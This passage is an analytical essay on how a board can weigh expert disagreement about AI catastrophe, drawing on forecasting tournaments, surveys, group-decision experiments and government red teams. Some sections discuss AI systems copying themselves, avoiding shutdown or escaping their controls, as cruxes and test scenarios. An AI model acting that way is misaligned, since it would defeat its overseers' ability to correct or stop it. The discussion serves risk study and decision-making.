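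The organisers should report the spread of the experts' estimates as well as the average, and the equal-weight result as well as any performance-weighted one. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as they did for the company, the board should check whether the calibration questions resemble the question it faces, and whether changing one answer would reverse the decision. Ideally, the experts approve the calibration questions before anyone answers them, because an expert who has just scored badly has an obvious reason to call them irrelevant.

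## Expert elicitation on catastrophes that have not happened

Organisers can score experts on questions whose answers are on record, such as how many beef samples contain salmonella. They cannot score forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 in time for the scores to be useful. Researchers have tried to get round this by scoring people on related questions that resolve sooner, and by asking people who disagree to work out together what would change their minds.

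### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the tournament's full report, 169 people took part. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years away, and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

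*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants worked alone first, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their answers again. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to pay participants for accuracy, the organizers tried giving bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' answers.

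The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the experts' median for extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

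This is weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it seems, because some participants barely argued. In the online discussion of the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up were also unusual in that about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about these risks.

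The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but had no test results to support this. A board that wants an estimate of a tiny probability should ask for it both as odds and as a percentage, and distrust any expert whose two answers differ widely.

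Participants who worried about one threat also tended to worry about the others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares their answers about a catastrophe with no obvious connection to AI. The third of participants most worried about AI gave it a 0.14% chance, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. Part of the dispute about AI may therefore come from differences in people's general tendency to expect disaster.

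The same paper argues that the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic, because superforecasters who were too optimistic in general would have learned this from their scores. That argument is reasonable for general optimism but much weaker for excessive optimism about rare catastrophes alone. A forecaster with that bias would be right in almost every two-year period and would rarely get a bad score.

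### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules tend to predict well. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

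Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

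The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' had been $3.50. The experts also overestimated the growth of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

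For every risk, the correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risk was close to zero and not statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the study could easily have missed a modest connection. Still, a board has no basis in these results for giving more weight to either side's figure for 2100.

A worried expert might reply that the superforecasters did badly on the AI questions, which should count for more than the rest. This argument would be strong if the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve, but the institute's next project suggests that they don't.

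### Searching for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail, and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

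The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, so the gap between the camps does not measure how much experts disagree in general.

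Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. They then chose four for about an hour's work.

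For each question, participants gave the probability that an event would happen by 2030 and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers could then work out the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen, because a person's present estimate of the risk has to be the average of the risks with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change someone's belief. A question about a terrifying event can therefore score badly if nobody thinks the event will happen. In one example, a worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and without that event her estimate would rise to 29.7%. On the researchers' scale, a question like this is 5% to 10% as informative as learning for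 certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each camp had a question that informative.

The arguments had little effect on participants' estimates. The worried camp's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical camp's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the project. Excluding one sceptic who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

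One of the best cruxes was whether an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A demonstration would move the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments, and years of AI progress without one would reassure the worried camp. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Most of the other good questions mattered to only one camp. The worried participants wanted to know about the progress of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' questions tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Research that answered one camp's doubts might therefore not change the other's mind. Neither camp's view depended strongly on AI's near-term effect on the economy, though people often discuss it. Whether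 their own peers would change their minds was highly informative for both camps.

Nobody found a question that would bring the camps together, partly for a mathematical reason. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising his estimate to 1%. If he did, his estimate today should already be higher than 0.1%.

By the end, the two camps had a much clearer idea of where they disagreed. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 88% in the worried camp and 90% in the sceptical one. But the worried camp expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their risk estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer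 period and a wider range of harms. The worried camp gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Many sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large animals that died out when humans arrived. The sceptics also gave less weight to arguments that depend on many theoretical steps. A two-month project is unlikely to settle such differences.

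Other adversarial collaborations have also led few participants to switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The typical result was a better understanding of when each side's theory holds, which is still useful to a board that does not expect a consensus.

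### What counts as a catastrophe

Two surveys from 2026 show how much an estimate depends on what the organisers ask. The first is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of that wave, which ran in May and June 2026.

The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median probability of this happening by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

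In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective action before one killed 10% of humanity. A board can use this disagreement to ask which warning signs would lead to action and who would have to act. But the fivefold difference does not measure what a pause would achieve. One company's pause may hardly affect the pace of AI worldwide, and a world of rapid progress could be more dangerous for other reasons.

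The panel gave much higher probabilities for a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about this kind of event, the opposite of the tournament's result on extinction.

The second survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts about 24 risks, including cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental harm. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the period from late 2025 to 2030. Assuming that organisations would add no new safeguards, the experts gave a catastrophic outcome an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for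 AI with dangerous capabilities.

These numbers are alarming, but the study defined "catastrophic" broadly. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test showed that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The FBI alone recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which at that rate would total about $105 billion over five years. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore have reached the catastrophic threshold by counting ordinary fraud, if AI was responsible for most of it.

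| Survey | Harm from AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Worried 20%, sceptical 0.12% |
| Longitudinal panel, experts | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | Rapid progress 10%, slow progress 2% |
| Longitudinal panel, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
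| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

The choice of experts probably raised the Delphi figures too. The researchers invited people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others nominate themselves on a public form. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included government policymakers, university researchers, risk specialists at large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own speciality,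 where concern may be highest.

The Delphi estimates are means, while the others in the table are medians, and the two can differ a lot. Among the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, the final mean was 0.46%, almost four times the median.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management systems. That seems right for a million deaths, but a government might reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing $100 billion in return for much larger gains. A board also can't add up the 18 risks, because the same disaster could count under several of them.

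The experts also estimated the risks if organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, although experts may have had very different efforts in mind. The survey did not cover which safeguards would work, so it is little help to a board choosing between a pause and new safety rules.

### How a board can use a crux

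A board should first check whether the disagreement affects its decision. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that even the low risks they estimated were far too high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the company board counted a catastrophe as a loss of 83,500 units instead of 2,000, it should stop even at the sceptical camp's 0.12%, and would have no reason to argue about the probability.

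If the loss is 2,000, the disagreement does matter, so the board could ask its advisers to find a crux. They might propose testing whether the company's system can escape its controls.

| | Chance that the system escapes | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it does not | Risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried adviser | 50% | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Sceptical adviser | 10% | 0.75% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

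Before the test, the equal-weight linear pool and the logarithmic pool lead to opposite decisions. If the system does not escape, both advisers' estimates will fall below the 4.8% decision threshold, and both will support going ahead. If it does escape, their estimates will be further apart than before, but the linear pool will be 18.4% and the logarithmic pool 6.1%, so the board should stop under either formula. The board can therefore decide without finding out which adviser was right.

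The test is especially useful because the advisers expect different results. If the board averages their forecasts, giving the system a 30% chance of escaping, it should expect the gap between the advisers to shrink from about 20 percentage points to 13. If both had given escape the same chance, the gap would on average have stayed the same, because each adviser's current estimate already allows for both results. A board looking for cruxes should therefore ask its advisers what they expect in the next year or two and look closely at the questions on which they differ.

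The advisers must also agree beforehand on a precise definition of an escape, or each could explain away an unwelcome result. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that people could read the same question differently. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system that resists a government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the definition.

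Few real cruxes will work as well as this one, so a board should set a deadline for the search and decide in advance which rule to use if the advisers find nothing that could change the decision.

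## Experiments on organised disagreement in groups

A board that looks for a crux usually has to wait for new evidence, but its members may already have some of the evidence it needs and not have mentioned it. Suppose three advisers all know the same four reasons for going ahead with a project, and each also knows of two warning signs that the others don't. Each adviser sees four points in favour and two against, so all three recommend going ahead. Together they know of six warning signs and only four reasons to go ahead, so if every point counts equally, the board should stop.

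Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each of them holds alone.

### Why groups miss what their members know

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When everyone read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. These groups still had all eight good points between them, but only 18% chose A. Where the students' information favoured B, discussion made things worse, raising the share who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

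Facts that more members know are more likely to come up, partly because more people can mention them. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

The problem is common and hard to fix. Jarrett (2009) describes a review of 72 studies of 4,795 groups, which found that groups spend most of their time discussing information their members already share. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate and gave them a rating for each characteristic so that they would agree on what counted as good. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

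### Groups that began by disagreeing

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups make decisions. Students acted as a committee choosing a long-distance pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while the other three each had four good and six bad. In a trial run, 87% of students who saw all the information picked C.

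In the main experiment, most students saw only part of the information about the candidates. They read all four good points about each of C's rivals but only two of the six bad ones. They also read all three bad points about C but only three of the seven good ones. C therefore looked like the weakest candidate. The students privately wrote down their choices and gave back their notes. The researchers then used these choices to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed with each other. They told the groups that members had some different information, that one candidate was clearly the best and that the decision had to be unanimous.

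| How the group started | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| All members had all the information | 19 | 100% |

The amount of disagreement made almost no difference. Groups split two against one did about as well as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates.

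The strongest result is the rise from 26% to 62% when one member was right. That member had no more information than the others and could not have proved the case alone. The rise from 7% to 26% is less certain, because only two of the groups that began in agreement chose C, and if one more had done so, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers also could not assign students to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with the preferences the students formed.

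Videos of the discussions suggest how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They raised 71% of the available facts instead of 54%, and repeated each one more than twice as often. They also favoured facts that supported their own choices less when repeating information. They scored 0.54, compared with 0.65 for groups that agreed, on a scale where 0.5 is a balanced discussion and 1 means that speakers repeat only facts supporting their own choice. Members of one group that agreed compared preferences, found that they matched and stopped without discussing any facts.

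The longer discussions helped because they covered more of the facts about C. Groups that agreed raised 46% of these facts. Groups that disagreed raised 58% when nobody supported C and 77% when somebody did. Once the researchers controlled for how much each group had discussed C, disagreement had no significant further effect.

Stasser and Titus had tried something similar, giving half of each group information favouring B and the other half information favouring C, but only 12% of groups chose A. However, many of the students did not prefer the candidate their information favoured. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a calculation that preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of the 57 groups, so the earlier experiment may not have created enough disagreement to test the idea.

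A longer discussion does not always lead to a better decision. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, gave a modified version of the pilot task to 30 groups. Some groups first did a jigsaw exercise that taught them either to look for facts only one person knew or to question their first preference. The training increased the number of facts they discussed but did not improve their decisions. Disagreement improved decisions only in groups without the training. These results are tentative because each condition had only five groups. However, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, also found that groups sometimes missed the best option even when nothing was wrong with their discussion, because people can hear a new fact and still give it too little weight.

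### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A board without a dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, who criticises the favoured plan but doesn't have to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, critics present a full counter-plan based on different assumptions, and the group debates both plans before deciding. Researchers often compare these methods with a consensus approach, in which members talk until they agree.

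In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus. Groups using either of the first two methods produced better recommendations than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. Both methods again led to better decisions than consensus, but this time they did not differ from each other. In Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, groups using either method produced better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone, while consensus groups did not.

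Later studies disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better ones. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found that such groups produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found that dialectical inquiry left companies better placed for the long term in a business game played by students and experienced managers. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and concluded that experiments favour the devil's advocate, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Because the evidence is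 mixed, a board can reasonably choose whichever method is easier to run.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace a sincere one. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from one of her books, describes an experiment in which people considered a compensation case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. In some conditions, another person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The researchers had programmed the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of ways to support their original view.

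*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Authentic dissent worked better than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate agreed with the assigned position, disagreed with it or had an unknown opinion. Nemeth argues in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that nobody can have a real argument with someone who is pretending.

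Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this bias in 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. Real disagreement among group members reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly by affecting how confident they were.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

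Schweiger's and Nemeth's experiments compared the devil's advocate with different alternatives and measured different things. Their results may therefore not conflict, although Schweiger's seem to support using a devil's advocate and Nemeth's seem to count against it.

| Source | Devil's advocate compared with | Outcome measured | How the devil's advocate did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Discussion until consensus | Quality of the group's decision | Better |
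| Nemeth and colleagues | A sincere dissenter | Number and quality of solutions | Worse |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement among members | Bias in the search for information | Worse |

A devil's advocate can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Some of this research involved no group discussion. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, people received the criticism in writing or on video, and the usual comparison was a staff expert's proposal without criticism.

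The benefit may also come from a different source. Appointing a devil's advocate gives a group extra objections and a more orderly procedure, and either could improve its decision. Nemeth kept the arguments the same, so her results measure only the effect of sincerity.

An assigned critic also knows only what he or she has found out, which may limit the method's value for hidden profiles. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups that talked freely, but they warned that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, tested a related procedure in which members had to argue for particular options. Groups raised more facts, but Klocke lists the procedure among those that failed to improve decisions.

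Genuine and assigned dissent can work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups repeatedly decide how to divide money between two options. People in this position often keep backing the losing option. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. A board reviewing a troubled project it approved may therefore want an assigned critic even if it already has dissenters.

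### What disagreement costs

In the 1986 experiment, members of consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work together again. The middle managers in the 1989 study also accepted their group's decision less readily after organised conflict, and Waddell and colleagues found more personal friction in groups with a devil's advocate. In *The Boundaries Extended*, by contrast, participants were most satisfied with dialectical inquiry.

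These drawbacks matter to a board that has to carry out its own decision, because a director who resents how the board reached a conditional approval may not enforce the conditions vigorously. Practice seems to help, since the managers made better decisions in less time and reacted more favourably to the process as they gained experience with the methods.

### How far the results apply to a board

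Most of these experiments used groups of three or four people, often students, who talked for less than an hour. The facts in the hidden-profile tasks were true, about equally important and clearly good or bad. In the pilot study, the researchers told the groups that a best answer existed. A board's advisers may dispute whether a fact is true or how much it matters, and pooling information won't settle how to weigh the neighbours' consent. Stasser and Titus also defined the "best" candidate as the one that the group's combined information favoured, so a group can pool its information perfectly and still be wrong if that information is incomplete.

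Disagreement probably helps less when everyone already has the same facts. The worried and the sceptical participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates. A hidden profile is more likely on a board whose members come from different fields, such as virology, engineering and law, than among people who have read the same reports.

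Standing boards, whose members know each other, may do better than the student groups. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When each important clue was known to only one member, groups containing people who knew each other were more likely to identify the culprit than groups of strangers.

### Running a meeting that is already divided

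A board whose experts sincerely disagree already has the more useful kind of dissent, so it should focus on getting their facts discussed. Members should submit their evidence before anyone says how they would vote. Klocke describes an experiment in which just learning the other members' preferences made people less likely to solve a hidden profile, a problem whose best answer emerges only when members pool facts they hold separately. The chair could circulate a list of all the facts, marking those that only one person supplied, and hold any straw vote after the board has discussed them.

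Klocke lists measures that improved decisions in earlier experiments, including telling a group who is the expert on what and asking it to rank every option instead of picking one. Ranking suits a pacing decision well. In the pilot study, 12 of the groups that began by disagreeing chose the best candidate, whom no member had preferred at the start. Similarly, directors split between full speed and a permanent stop may find that the evidence supports approval in stages, which none of them had proposed.

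The chair should hold back at first. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research in which, when the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option, groups decided better under a leader who invited contributions than under a directive one. Stopping regularly to summarise the discussion may also help. *Group-level integrative complexity*, by Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, reports an experiment with 48 groups of four students in which disagreement brought out more perspectives and step-by-step summaries helped groups connect them. The experiment measured the complexity of the groups' reasoning, which does not guarantee a correct decision.

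If the members all agree, the board should first look for an outsider who sincerely disagrees. If it can't find one, a devil's advocate is still better than no critic, and a red team with its own staff and access to the evidence may do more.

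## Red teams and blue teams in government decisions

The term "red team" covers two different jobs. One is attacking a system to find its faults. For example, hired hackers try to break into a bank's network, or testers try to get an AI model to help with a weapon. If they succeed, they have proved that a fault exists. The other job is attacking the case for a decision, such as the evidence that a laboratory is safe enough to license. This produces arguments, which the board still has to evaluate.

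Armed forces have written much of the official guidance on how to challenge a decision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *A Guide to Red Teaming* (2010) includes a part for civilian or military organisations considering a formal red team. The ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) moved away from independent teams towards a "red team mindset" that anyone can adopt. A mindset costs less than a team, but people who adopt it are still checking their own work. Few studies have measured whether red teams improve real decisions, so a board has to rely on laboratory experiments with assigned critics and on a few well-documented government cases.

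### How an exercise works

The physicist Steven Koonin, an energy official under President Obama, proposed a red-team review of climate science in a 2017 newspaper article. Curry (2017), in *A ‘Red Team’ Exercise Would Strengthen Climate Science*, reproduced the article and endorsed it. A board could adapt his plan as follows:

1. The board chooses a written report or safety case and states the question it wants answered.
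2. It appoints a referee whom both sides accept and who has no stake in the answer. The referee approves the members of each team.
3. Both teams get the same data and comparable time and staff.
4. The red team writes down each claim it disputes and why. The blue team replies in writing, and the exchange continues until it stops producing anything new.
5. The referee holds hearings, where each team can question the other's witnesses.
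6. The referee reports which claims both teams accept, which they still dispute and which a test could settle.
7. The board answers the report in writing before it acts.

The referee in Koonin's plan was a commission with balanced membership and technical credentials, led by people from outside climate science. The plan ended with the hearings and did not require officials to respond. CART's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) uses "white team" for the people who coordinate an exercise.

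If a red team attacked the safety case for the company's project, part of the referee's report might look like this:

| Claim | Status | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown system failed in 3 of 200 trials | Agreed | Use the figure |
| It would fail more often at full scale | Disputed, but a larger trial could settle it | Order the trial if the result could move the risk past 4.8% |
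| A rival will launch within a year anyway | Disputed, and no test would give an answer in time | Make its own judgement, after asking people who know the rival |

### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted governments to settle scientific disputes in a similar way. *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1993), a reprint of their 1976 report for a presidential advisory group, proposed a trial. Physics Today (1976) described the procedure. A body facing a policy decision would pay for an inquiry. Advocates of the conflicting views would agree on the question and choose scientists from other fields as judges. The judges and advocates would examine each side's claimed facts to narrow the dispute to its essentials. After witnesses testified and were cross-examined, the judges would report what they regarded as the facts and leave the policy to others.

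No government made the court a regular institution. In May 1976, Physics Today reported that the task force had not chosen an issue for a trial run or set a timetable. The court's design probably made it hard to start. An agency had to pay for a finding that might go against it, and opponents had to agree on a question even though the side winning politically had little reason to cooperate.

Separating facts from values would also have been difficult. In Douglas's toxicology example, the data often fit two different curves, so judges who declared one curve to be fact would have been deciding how much protection the public should get. They could have reported that the data fit both, which is useful to know but does not settle the dispute.

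### Team B

In the 1970s, the director of the CIA sent the president a regular National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed these estimates understated how fast the Soviet Union was arming. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978), the advisers proposed a rival analysis in 1975. The CIA director, William Colby, put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

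Team B consisted of three outside panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. They had access to the same data as the government's analysts, and the advisers who had criticised the estimates helped choose their members. According to CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Richard Pipes, a Harvard specialist on Russia, led the objectives panel, and attendees included Paul Wolfowitz and several generals. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes a critic who complained that every member had built a career on alarm about the Soviet Union.

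The objectives panel concluded that the Soviet Union intended to overtake the United States in nuclear arms and was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It thought government analysts had missed this in the official estimates because they judged Soviet forces by the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each side needs only enough weapons to deter the other.

The two sides wrote their drafts separately and then met for three formal confrontations. The Senate committee found the technical panels constructive, with give and take on both sides. The objectives panel was less productive. The organisers had agreed that it would write alternatives to the current estimate, but it spent much of its effort attacking old ones. The intelligence agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate the panel's eminent members. Someone also leaked details to the press, and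 one article wrongly reported that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate.

*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a critique in the CIA's files, dismissed the charge of consistent underestimation as "far too simplistic". But it accepted the panel's main complaint, that the agencies put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought.

It is hard to say whose estimates were better, and the Senate committee declined to judge. At least one of Team B's forecasts was much too high. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. But the official estimates had been too low. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that they had first predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the American number of missiles, and then that the Soviets were unlikely to go far beyond it. The main dispute was about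 what Soviet leaders intended, and counting bombers or missiles cannot settle that.

The senators also disagreed about the lessons. The committee approved of outside review but thought the choice of members had predetermined the objectives panel's conclusions. Senator Gary Hart considered the exercise a disguised political effort to get a bleaker estimate, and pointed out that government departments could already record their dissent. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the panel's job was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with those estimates. He suggested that a similar team in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Wallop wanted more such contests, and argued that nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was true.

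Hart and Moynihan are both partly right, because a red team's verdict and its arguments are different kinds of evidence. Suppose the company board puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and appoints a red team of known opponents. They would call the project dangerous 95% of the time if it were dangerous and 90% if it were safe, so a verdict of "dangerous" should raise the board's estimate only to 3.2%. A more open-minded panel might call the project dangerous 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% if it were safe. The same verdict from that panel would raise the estimate to 11%, well over the 4.8% threshold.

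The hostile team may still find a real flaw in the shutdown system, and the flaw matters whoever finds it. A board should therefore give little weight to such a team's conclusion but check each of its criticisms.

### The climate proposals

Koonin argued that official summaries of climate science hid disagreements among researchers. One of his examples was a 2014 American assessment that reported an increase in Atlantic hurricanes since the early 1980s but did not mention comparable decreases in earlier decades. He thought a public red team exercise could expose weaknesses in the consensus or, if the blue team answered the criticisms well, strengthen it.

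Critics thought scientists were already doing a red team's work. An article on Skeptical Science, a climate website, argued that researchers attack one another's errors every day, partly through peer review. Koonin answered that peer review is usually confidential, so the public cannot follow the argument. WRI's *Pruitt's "Red Team-Blue Team" Exercise a Bad Fit for EPA Climate Science* objected to matching the scientific consensus with an equal number of opponents.

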